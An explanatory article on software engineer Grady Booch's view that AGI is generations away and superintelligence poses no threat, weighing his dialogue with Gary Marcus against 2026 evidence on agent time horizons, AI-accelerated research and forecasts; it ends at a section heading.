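# Grady Booch's dismissal of near-term AGI and AI doom

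## Who Grady Booch is and where he has spoken about AI

Grady Booch (born 1955) is an American software engineer, best known as one of the three creators of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software design. He joined IBM in 2003 and spent most of his time there as Chief Scientist for Software Engineering in its research division. Over the past decade or so he has become a prominent sceptic about artificial intelligence. He argues that a machine with a person's general abilities is generations away, that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are unreliable and oversold, and that a superintelligent machine poses no threat to humanity.

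Booch's main opponents disagree with him about different things. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares his low opinion of language models but expects human-level AI sooner. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and has predicted that AI could soon replace software engineers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far smarter than people could threaten humanity's existence.

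Booch is an unusual AI sceptic because he thinks the mind is computable, has spent years studying the architecture of the brain, and writes code with Claude. His doubts come from his experience over his career.

### A career in large systems

Booch talked about his background in February 2026 on Oxide and Friends, a podcast run by the computer company Oxide. At twelve he used individual transistors to build a computer, which he would now call a calculator with extended memory. A salesman at the IBM office in Amarillo, Texas, gave him a Fortran manual, probably expecting never to see him again, but Booch came back a week later with a program. After the Air Force Academy he went to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He recalls that the military, not industry, was then building the largest systems, including some that merged the readings of 40 radars around the world in real time. His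 later remarks on AI reflect this experience with large systems. He tends to grant that the components are improving and to doubt that anyone knows how to join them up.

The Department of Defense then asked him to work out how programmers should use Ada, its new programming language. Programmers usually split a program into procedures, the steps of a calculation, but Booch used object-oriented design, which splits it into objects that each combine some data with the operations on that data (a bank account, for example, holds a balance and accepts deposits). A biography published in Danaylov's *Enjoy the beauty of what you're doing but also take responsibility!* (2014) credits him with originating the term and the practice, though Booch says he was one of many and happened to have a platform. He built a company, Rational Software, around such methods, and in the 1990s developed UML with Ivar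 Jacobson and James Rumbaugh. IBM bought Rational in February 2003, according to *Grady Booch*, a profile by SIGAda, the Ada group of the professional society ACM, and Booch moved into IBM Research in 2008.

IBM made Booch a Fellow in 2003, a title it calls its “pre-eminent technical distinction” and has awarded only 340 times since 1963 (IBM, 2026). He also received the Computer Pioneer Award for the object modelling that led to UML (IEEE, 2016). He has no comparable standing in machine learning. That doesn't make him wrong about it, but his authority is stronger on how people build and maintain large systems than on how far a given training method can go.

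Architecture, in his usage, means the design decisions that would cost the most to change later. He also holds that the whole history of software engineering is one of rising levels of abstraction, in which programmers keep moving away from the machine's own instructions and towards the terms in which people think. Compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, were an early step, and he now describes Claude as another. Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, recorded Booch saying almost the same sentence about abstraction in a 2015 keynote, two years before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was invented. So Booch did not make up the theory to explain AI away. But because he already held it, he might have fitted any evidence about AI to it.

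His research at IBM turned to embodied cognition, the study of intelligence as something tied to a body and its surroundings. According to the biography TED published with his November 2016 talk, *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, he led IBM's work in that field and was chief scientist for Watson/M, part of the Watson line of AI systems. By 2025, according to Researchr's *Grady Booch*, a conference biography, he had spent several years working with a group of neuroscientists on a “pattern language of the brain”. A pattern language is a catalogue of designs that recur because they work. Software engineers had long used them for programs, and Booch was looking for the equivalent in nervous tissue. He has also experimented with his own design for an artificial mind, called Self.

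Booch is also a historian of computing. In 2011 he launched *Computing: The Human Experience*, a documentary project for a general audience. InfoQ (2011) reported that he and his wife Jan planned 11 episodes, and Gianchandani (2011), in *Explaining Why Computing is Important*, listed a book, an app and a school curriculum to go with them. In October 2025 Booch wrote on Bluesky, a social network, that he had collated almost 6,000 books as research for the project, and he was still working on it in 2026. He told Marcus, in *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, that being a historian of computing had left him with a “jaded and cynical view” of the field's optimism.

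Booch's current title is uncertain. TeamDay's *Grady Booch*, a profile on an AI news site, lists him as “Chief Scientist for Software Engineering & IBM Fellow Emeritus”, which combines a current post with a retired one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*, the page for a February 2026 podcast interview, lists him as chief scientist without “emeritus”. He reportedly left IBM's Almaden research laboratory in December 2025, which would make “emeritus” plausible and the podcast's description slightly out of date, but no announcement from IBM or Booch has surfaced to settle it. It is safe to describe him as an IBM Fellow since 2003 and, for many years, IBM's Chief Scientist for Software Engineering.

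On Oxide and Friends, Booch discounted Amodei's forecasts because Amodei is trying to sell a business. Booch's own talk telling the public not to fear AI deserves some of the same skepticism, because he gave it at TED@IBM, an event tied to his employer, while he was leading AI research at IBM.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental task. No definition is universally accepted, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* acknowledges. Marcus's definition requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability at or above the human level. Booch avoids the term when he can because he thinks it carries too much “emotional and historic baggage”. This makes his forecasts hard to score, because a prediction that AGI is generations away means little until the speaker has said what would count as AGI.

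A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. IBM's page gives the example of a machine only as intelligent as an average person, which could qualify as AGI but would not be a superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. ChatGPT and Claude are both built on one. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. When Booch debated Marcus in 2023, their example was ChatGPT, a chatbot. By 2026 Booch was talking about Claude as something that refactors and automates software. A criticism that was fair to the chatbot needs checking again before anyone applies it to the agent.

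### What he has said, and when

These are his main public statements on AI, with the later items from 2026 included.

- 28 February 2014: in an interview with Danaylov for Singularity Weblog, he discussed whether intelligence is computable and gave his view of the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence outruns human control.
- November 2016: in his TED talk, which TED put online in 2017, he told the audience that fears of a superintelligence are unfounded.
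- 2023: in a written dialogue with Marcus he put AGI “a few generations” away.
- March 2023: his name appeared among the signatories of an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- March to November 2025: he posted on Bluesky about minds, computing and history, and on 13 November likened advanced AI hype to grift.
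- 29 August 2025: on a podcast, Rock the JVM's *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing* (2025), he discussed fear-mongering, overhype and security holes in code written by language models.
- 4 February 2026: he answered Amodei on The Pragmatic Engineer and described AI coding tools as one more rise in abstraction.
- 7 February 2026: on Oxide and Friends he said that billionaires worry him and superintelligence does not.
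- 20 October 2026: Leanpub (2026) announced a guide for software and AI architects by Shweta Vohra, with a foreword by Booch.

The two February dates come from StationLM, a podcast index. The foreword is the most recent item, but its announcement doesn't quote him. His last substantial statements in this list are from February 2026, so the list doesn't include his views on anything AI systems have done since. He posts often, so he may well have made later remarks.

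The dialogue with Marcus is the best source, a full and very lightly edited text that both men approved before publication. It is undated, but Marcus writes as though the current year is 2023. A mirror site has a full transcript of the TED talk, also without a date for the talk. The 2014 interview and the Rock the JVM episode are available as recordings with lists of topics, but the lists don't include Booch's conclusions. The Pragmatic Engineer's page condenses a 77-minute conversation into ten observations, partly in Booch's words and partly in the host's.

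The Oxide and Friends transcript is long and candid, but it needs care because it appears to be automatic and contains errors. Ada comes out as “AIDA” and Claude, in places, as “clod”. When Booch recalls how Bostrom's book annoyed him into giving the TED talk, he seems to tell Elon Musk “you're adult”, where he almost certainly said “you're a dolt”. One of his central claims, that language models cannot do abductive reasoning (forming a theory to explain some data), first appears as “incapable duct reasoning”, but he repeated it.

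Booch's social media posts are the weakest part of the record. A third-party mirror preserves his Bluesky messages from March to November 2025 with timestamps, but his posts on X are often traceable only through other people's quotations, without the surrounding thread. This gap matters because he has done much of his arguing on X. He says he has “bashed” Amodei there many times, and the dialogue with Marcus began with a tweet. A quotation from an X post deserves less weight than a line from the dialogue, where he had room to qualify his claims and did so.

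### Three claims that can come apart

Booch tends to discuss the date of AGI, the worth of language models and the danger of superintelligence together. A reader can accept his views on some of these and reject his views on others without contradiction.

Marcus regards language models as a detour, but he still expects AGI, quite possibly before the end of this century, because he expects researchers to find a better approach. Doubting language models therefore doesn't commit anyone to a distant AGI. It is just as coherent to think that language models could be worth what companies charge for them while AGI is still a century away. Booch is partway to that position, since he told Oxide and Friends that Claude had been great for his own work in Swift, Python and other languages.

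Whether AGI would be dangerous is a separate question from when it will arrive. A machine that arrives in 2150 could still be impossible to control. If Booch is right that knowing a great deal does not give a machine power over the world, even one that arrived next year could be harmless. His reassurance depends partly on AGI being far off, since he told Marcus that a synthetic intelligence appearing within a single generation would frighten him. But his TED talk hardly relies on that. In it he says that engineers can build something very much like HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without the homicidal tendencies, and then gives other reasons for not fearing it.

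Booch sometimes conflates the claims. On Oxide and Friends he went from saying that language models cannot form theories to saying that he is not worried about them, and then that he is not worried about superintelligence. That last step works only if a superintelligence would have to be a language model. Booch can't easily assume that, because he had told Marcus that transformers are not enough and that a synthetic mind would need planning, goals, agency and much else. The limits of today's models might be a reason to expect a long wait, but they are little evidence of how a quite different machine would behave.

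Different evidence would also count against each of his claims. Tests of models and agents, and records of how they perform in real work, help show whether companies oversell them. The date of AGI depends on how many discoveries remain and how fast they come, which is much harder to measure. The threat from a superintelligence depends on what a capable machine with its own goals could do and whether people could stop it. If coding agents turn out to be as good as Amodei says, Booch will have been wrong about the hype but could still be right about Bostrom.

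## Why Booch thinks AGI is generations away

The only source for Booch's forecast is the dialogue that Marcus published in his newsletter. In it, Booch says that Marcus expects AGI within a few decades, while he himself thinks “it is more like a few generations”. The dialogue probably dates from late January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, because *Artificial General Intelligence in our lifetime?*, an issue of the technology newsletter Ben's Bites, recommended it alongside news that CNET had paused its AI-written stories and that ChatGPT had passed a Wharton business exam.

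Marcus included the tweet that prompted the conversation as an image, and its wording and date have not turned up anywhere else. The dialogue's title may echo the tweet, but it isn't necessarily a quotation from Booch. No other X post in which he predicts when AGI will arrive has surfaced, and his 2025 Bluesky posts don't give a date.

"A few generations" is vague. If a generation lasts 25 years and a few means three or four, Booch is predicting a wait of 75 to 100 years. Marcus said "quite possibly before the end of this century" and argued about the next 75 years, so Booch made him sound more optimistic than he was. The two forecasts barely overlap, though an AGI built in 2098 would fit both.

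### The argument step by step

Booch didn't number his premises, but his side of the dialogue comes to this:

1. The mind is computable, so people can in principle build a synthetic one.
2. Researchers have made real progress on the parts of a mind and will make more.
3. Nobody knows how to join those parts into a whole.
4. Joining them is a problem of architecture, which larger models and better hardware won't solve.
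5. Solving a problem like that takes generations.
6. So AGI is a few generations away.

Booch's forecast depends on the claim about generations, which he asserts more than he argues for. The claims leading up to it could all be true, and AGI could still arrive in 2035 if someone found the right design in 2034.

Booch believes that the mind is computable, which not everyone accepts. The abstract of his Computer History Museum lecture, *I Think, Therefore I Am*, uses Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to represent those who agree and the physicist Roger Penrose to represent those who don't. Booch holds this view as a computer scientist, and he said in his 2010 IBM research report, *On The Ontological Nature of Software-Intensive Systems*, that he was not a neuroscientist. Marcus also believes that the mind is computable, so their dialogue doesn't test the claim. The belief does commit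 Booch to saying that AGI will come eventually, and he told Marcus that he expects a synthetic mind “someday”.

Booch is surprisingly optimistic about the individual components of AGI. Over the next few decades he expects “astonishing progress” in deduction (working out what follows from premises), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (inferring the best explanation), and in machines that direct their own learning. He thinks breakthroughs are likely in memory and in a machine's theories of the world, of other minds and of itself. He is doubtful about common sense. He thinks planning, decision making, goals and agency, choosing actions, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and subjective experience still need work. But he predicts “interesting progress” in all of these within a decade, so the components can't be the main reason he expects AGI to take several generations.

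Booch arranges these abilities on a spectrum from intelligence, by which he means reasoning and learning, through consciousness and self-consciousness, to sentience and then sapience. He doesn't define the later stages, and he also calls the whole spectrum “synthetic sentience”. The order is odd too, because philosophers mostly use “sentience” for the capacity to feel, which a mouse probably has without much self-consciousness, so many would put it near the beginning.

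Booch thinks the hard part of building AGI is joining the parts together. He quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who said in 1990 that any answer to how a mind can exist in a physical world had to include the details, down to how the gears clank, and that this led Newell to worry about architecture. Marcus agrees, replying that “architecture is all” and calling the integration of the parts a huge unsolved problem.

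Many researchers shared their doubts about scale. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said much the same a month earlier. About a year later Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, bet that researchers would find another architecture as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks that came before them. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treated this as an admission that AGI requires a new architecture, but in the passage he quotes, Altman only bets that one exists. None of these opinions supports a long wait over a short one, since someone can think a new architecture is necessary and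 still expect it next year.

Booch also assumes that someone has to understand how the parts fit together before they can work together. But evolution produced minds without anyone understanding how. Training a neural network is similar, because engineers choose an objective and training finds an internal organisation that nobody designed. If a network can learn to combine memory, planning and reasoning this way, not knowing how to combine them ourselves is less of an obstacle than Booch supposes. In early 2023 he and Marcus could reasonably answer that no network had done it. Marcus's example was that a language model couldn't even check its output against Wikipedia. An agent with a web browser can now do that, though looking things up is a small part of what he meant by integration.

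### What a better design would need

Booch had already helped write a fuller account of the missing design. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI researchers borrow from theories of how people make decisions, above all the one in psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman divides thinking into system 1, which is quick, intuitive and often wrong, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. People use system 1 to catch a falling cup and system 2 to do long arithmetic.

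System 1 suggests shortcuts so that system 2 doesn't have to search every possible solution. System 1 also learns from the solutions system 2 accumulates, which is how reading becomes effortless. Booch and his co-authors draw what they call a very loose parallel with the two main traditions in AI. Machine learning, which finds patterns in data, resembles system 1, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules, resembles system 2. They think combining the two is the most promising route. But they warn that machine learning lacks things human intuition has, such as a basic grasp of cause and effect, so adding a logic program to a neural network wouldn't reproduce a person's abilities.

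A combined system also needs a way to decide which kind of thinking to use, which Booch and colleagues call governance. They suggest that the machine should switch to slow reasoning when fast thinking finds no answer, when a mistake would be costly or when somebody will want an explanation. To judge this, it needs introspection, a rough model of its own abilities that it can compare with the problem. For the architecture, they favour many simple components that each handle one skill, run independently and start when the governance triggers them.

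The authors report no experiments. They offer ten sets of research questions, including when slow reasoning should hand a problem back to fast reasoning, how to measure the quality of a hybrid system, and, in the last set, which architectural choices would best support their vision. Eleven researchers who had thought hard about joining the parts were still asking how to do it, which is decent evidence for Booch's claim that nobody knew. But that evidence dates from 2020, and some of his co-authors kept working on the problem. Seven of them joined Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) for a follow-up on metacognition, without Booch. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) also cites a 2022 paper that six of them co-wrote on generating plans with transformers, the technology Booch would soon call insufficient.

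Booch's own experiment, Self, drew on similar ideas. He told Marcus that it combined three ideas. In Minsky's “society of mind”, intelligence arises from many simple agents working together, none of them intelligent alone. The subsumption architecture of the roboticist Rodney Brooks controls a robot through layers of simple behaviours, in which higher layers can override lower ones. Douglas Hofstadter uses “strange loops”, systems that refer back to themselves, to explain the sense of being an “I”. Booch gave Marcus no results from Self and said he had only dabbled. On The Pragmatic Engineer in February 2026, he was still recommending Minsky's book.

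He also told a webinar audience that "embodiment is a requirement for true intelligence," according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *IBM Watson's Chief Scientist Shares Glimpse of the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. His example was asking a stranger where the elevator is and getting a nod in the right direction, which works only because both people are in the same place. If he means this strictly, AGI requires advances in robotics as well as software. But the webinar's abstract, *What is the Self?*, probably from 2017, lists an avatar, the walls of an operating room and a spacecraft as possible bodies for Watson. A room with cameras and a microphone is much easier to build than a capable robot, so the requirement delays AGI only if the body has to be something like a human one.

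### His reasons for expecting a long wait

Booch argues mainly from the history of failed optimism. He gave Marcus a list that starts with golems (which he attributes to Greek mythology, though they come from Jewish folklore), Mary Shelley's novel, Leonardo da Vinci's mechanical knights and Edison's talking dolls. It goes on to Norbert Wiener, who trusted analogue machines; Newell and Herbert Simon, who trusted formal logic; and Edward Feigenbaum, who trusted the collection of experts' knowledge. Booch's lectures on computing history cover the same history, and SIGCIS's *CHM lecture*, a write-up of one of them, lists six phases of AI, beginning with cybernetics. He sees today's faith in data and processors as the latest example of this optimism.

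Some of these people, such as Shelley, who wrote a novel, made no predictions. Minsky is a better example, because in 1967 he said that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In *A very very brief history of AI so far*, a set of slides from December 2022, Marcus points out that it had not been solved by 2012. He calls that 35 years later, but it was 45, so Minsky was further off than Marcus claimed.

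Altman is a more recent case. He suggested in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build it, and by August was saying that the term wasn't useful, as Fortune (2025) reported. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Booch teases in the dialogue for selling books about the singularity, told Marcus (2024) that he still expects AGI by 2029, so his prediction is still open. He defines AGI as an AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated person can.

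These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weak evidence of how long the wait will be. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how weak. If something hasn't happened for n years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it stays that way for another m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" at a conference in 1956, so by 2023 n was 67. The rule gives AGI a 27% chance of arriving within 25 years and a 52% chance within 75. These numbers are open to doubt because the rule ignores how much more money and talent the field has now than in 1956. But even taken at face value, a long run of failure leaves the odds about even at 75 years, the point on which Booch and Marcus disagree.

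When Marcus says that AGI is now mostly a matter of software, Booch draws on his own career to answer that it is “never just a matter of software”, and mentions Elon Musk's self-driving cars and the ageing code of the US tax service. Brooks makes a similar argument, citing Chris Urmson as a reality check on AGI. Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project, later said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly over 30 to 50 years. His estimate is a fair warning about how long technology takes to spread, but Booch and Marcus are arguing about when the first AGI will exist.

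Booch also cites the cognitive architectures he has studied. They include SOAR, which Newell helped create and which treats thinking as a search through possible steps towards a goal; ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human memory and skill; ChatGPT; and Self. In every case, he says, the designers believed they had found the right architecture, but there was “so much more to do”. He is better qualified than most people to judge this, but he doesn't tell Marcus what any of the designs failed at, so a reader can't tell whether they all met the same obstacle or different ones. A single discovery might remove a shared obstacle. He also concedes that, as a systems architect, he brings “bias and hubris” to the question.

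Booch also says that scientists have mapped the whole neural network of "the common worm", yet nobody sees armies of armoured artificial worms with laser beams. He presumably means *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long with 302 neurons. He has a good point, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one affects the next or how chemicals in the body change their behaviour. Even a complete diagram may therefore not be enough to predict what the worm will do. This is a strong objection to trying to reach AGI by copying a brain from a map.

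It counts for much less against people who aren't copying brains. Engineers built chess programs and translation software without understanding the worm, and nothing suggests they have to understand it before building a general intelligence. Marcus tells Booch that AGI doesn't have to replicate a person and that several kinds of design could probably achieve adaptability. Booch can't easily object, because he grants in the same dialogue that other kinds of intelligence are conceivable.

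His last argument is that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to people. That figure is too low, since animals with nervous systems already existed in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Later in the dialogue he gives “several million years” for the development of minds that can type to each other across an ocean, which fits the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. He doesn't say which period an engineer would have to match.

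Correcting the number hardly matters, because the pace of evolution is a poor guide to how fast engineers can work. Evolution makes small random changes without a goal, every intermediate animal has to survive and breed, and most of what evolves has nothing to do with reasoning. An engineer can aim at a result, copy a working part from someone else's machine, and throw away a failed design the same afternoon. Booch and his colleagues themselves noticed that a machine needn't have the brain's limits. They asked whether a machine might run several pieces of slow reasoning at once, where people can do only one, and whether its speed could make up for abilities it lacks.

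Booch's best defence is the number of attempts evolution needed. In June 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that the embodied mind is the product of “billions upon billions of failed experiments”. If working minds are that rare among possible designs, engineers may need a great many attempts too. Unlike evolution, they can work towards a goal, but that doesn't help much when nobody knows which designs would work. This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it can't be used to estimate a date. Booch accepts that people will do in about 100 years what he thinks took evolution 300 million, which is three million times faster. Someone who expects AGI in 30 years needs them to be ten million times faster, and the history of life gives no reason to prefer one multiple over the other.

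### Marcus's reply and his sum

Marcus answers with the history of other sciences. Alchemy became a respectable chemistry fairly quickly once chemists had the idea behind the periodic table. His main example is genetics, where biologists wasted years believing that genes were made of protein, until Oswald Avery showed in 1944 that they were made of DNA. Watson and Crick, with the help of Rosalind Franklin's data, worked out its structure by 1953. Others understood the basics of how cells use genes by the 1960s, and in 1983, just under 40 years after Avery's discovery, Kary Mullis had a method for copying DNA at will. Marcus thinks AI is on a similar wrong track with language models and could progress just as fast once it gets off.

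He also thinks AI has advantages that biology lacked. Researchers can test an idea on a computer immediately, and a good one spreads in months. Diffusion, a way of generating images that dates from 2015, spread that quickly once it caught on. Transformers, invented in 2017, were everywhere by 2023. The work is mainly software, so nobody has to wait for factories. Even a new kind of chip might take 30 years, but not 100.

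Marcus's genetics example is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress in the past guarantees slow progress in future, but he starts counting from Avery's breakthrough in 1944. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, 78 years before Avery's result and 117 years before scientists could copy DNA. Marcus's optimism is reasonable if AI in 2023 was where genetics was in 1944, but the same history supports Booch if AI was closer to where genetics was in 1866. Marcus partly admits this, saying that in his darkest moments he agrees with Booch, because John McCarthy was worrying about common sense in 1959 and Marcus still knows of no solution he can take very seriously.

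Booch's point about architecture is that AI researchers have to build something without a finished example whose workings they understand. The comparison with genetics doesn't address this, because biologists also had a working cell to take apart.

Marcus then reduces the dispute to arithmetic. The question, he says, is how many key discoveries remain and how long each one takes. Booch calls this “the right question” but gives no number. Marcus says that if AGI needs seven discoveries and the field makes one a decade, he still wins. The sum is easy to vary:

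| Discoveries needed | Years for each | Total wait | Date, counting from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 70 years | 2093 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 years | 2103 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 years | 2123 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 years | 2044 |

Marcus would lose if eight discoveries were needed instead of seven. He doesn't say why it should be seven, and he admits that nobody can predict when ideas will come. The time each discovery takes is just as uncertain, because it depends on what counts as a key discovery. LSTMs date from 1997 and transformers from 2017, so if only advances of that size count, one arrives every 20 years and seven would take 140. If diffusion counts too, the last two advances were only two years apart.

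The sum also depends on the assumptions that discoveries arrive one after another and that AGI exists as soon as the last one does. Booch disagrees with both. He expects progress on all the parts within the same decade, which would shorten the total, and then a long struggle to join them, which would lengthen it. He thinks the time needed to join them matters most, but Marcus's sum leaves it out, and Booch has no estimate for it either. His "few generations" is a hunch he hasn't derived from anything, though it deserves some weight because he has watched many large systems run late.

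### What would count as AGI

About halfway through the conversation, as Ben's Bites noted, Booch and Marcus realised they were defining AGI differently. Marcus asked Booch whether he meant that AGI would have to be sentient. Marcus sees no clear test for sentience and doesn't think AGI needs it. For him, something like the *Star Trek* computer, C-3PO or the assistant in the film *Her* would count as AGI whether or not it had feelings.

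This disagreement affects estimates of when AGI will arrive. IBM's page on AGI lists some definitions that require consciousness and others that require only human-level performance on cognitive tasks or the ability to do economically valuable work. If AGI means Booch's complete synthetic mind, with subjective experience and sapience, then researchers have to solve problems for which they have no agreed test, and "a few generations" could be optimistic. If it means Marcus's capable assistant, they can ignore everything on the spectrum that doesn't improve performance.

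Booch never answers Marcus yes or no about sentience. He endorses the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which doesn't mention feelings or consciousness. By adopting it, he mostly accepts Marcus's position and gives up the part of his spectrum that would best justify predicting a long wait for AGI.

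He also offers a test in which an AI that had learned to play video games would have to apply its skills to something completely different, such as operating a crane in a shipyard, finding its way along a New York street to go shopping, or cooking in a kitchen it had never seen. Marcus accepts this at once and proposes that the loser buy the pizza. The test is a much better basis for a bet than the word AGI, but all three tasks are physical, so even a brilliant program would fail them without a robot to control.

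Booch described another milestone, an AI that can recognise that it doesn't know how to do something, work out how to learn it, and keep trying until it gets a reasonable result. He told Marcus that this would be “a momentous shift”. A software agent can attempt it today, without a robot.

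## The case for earlier AGI and how Booch's missing abilities stand in 2026

The chatbot that Booch and Marcus discussed in 2023 answered one question at a time. An agent can now work alone on a piece of software for hours and sometimes finish it. People who expect AGI within years mostly base their forecast on how quickly that changed and on signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

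### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, then read off the task length at which the chance is 50%. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model was about 110 minutes, and that of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days (METR, 2026).

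This trend makes people expect AGI soon. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. That would take just over two years at the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and about four years at the older seven-month doubling time. Booch can be right that AGI is a few generations away only if the growth slows drastically or the time horizon is a poor guide to AGI.

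METR itself gives reasons to suspect the second. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running tracker, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can do whatever a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed lacked background on the tasks, as new hires would, so someone who knew the project would be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and agents do worse on messier work.

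The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such tests and real work is enormous. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data on research tasks, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. At the same success rate, METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

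OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more optimistic account of the same year, reporting that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. Both accounts can be right. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
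| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The length of tasks that agents complete half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. This is a crude calculation from two data points, and METR (2026) warns in a note on the limits of time horizons that a two-parameter curve can't fit both ends separately, so progress on long tasks can lower the 80% figure. Even so, agents seem to be gaining the ability to do long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable. Marcus's definition of AGI requires reliability at or above the human level, so the 80% figure should matter more to him.

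In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports, but the models did badly on tasks that needed judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so progress comes most easily on tasks where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Much of the case for early AGI therefore depends on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

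### The feedback loop and the forecasts

If AI speeds up AI research, better models will arrive sooner and speed it up further. Booch's argument from the field's slow history would then be much weaker, because people did nearly all of the past research.

The main evidence for such a loop comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

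Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report “is missing too much”. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the missing data.

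The report nevertheless changed some prominent forecasts. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The median is the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group had based this forecast on time horizons, but in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the method hugely weak in places. They didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

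Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

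Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They deserve credit for publishing the miss, but a model that was so far off within three months isn't a secure basis for predicting a date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is very worried about AI, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

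If the AI Futures Project is right, AGI could arrive in about a year, rather than the few generations Booch estimated. But the project's milestones leave out most of what he means by embodiment. White-collar work rarely involves heavy machinery such as cranes, so AI could automate all of it and still fail all three tests he gave Marcus.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

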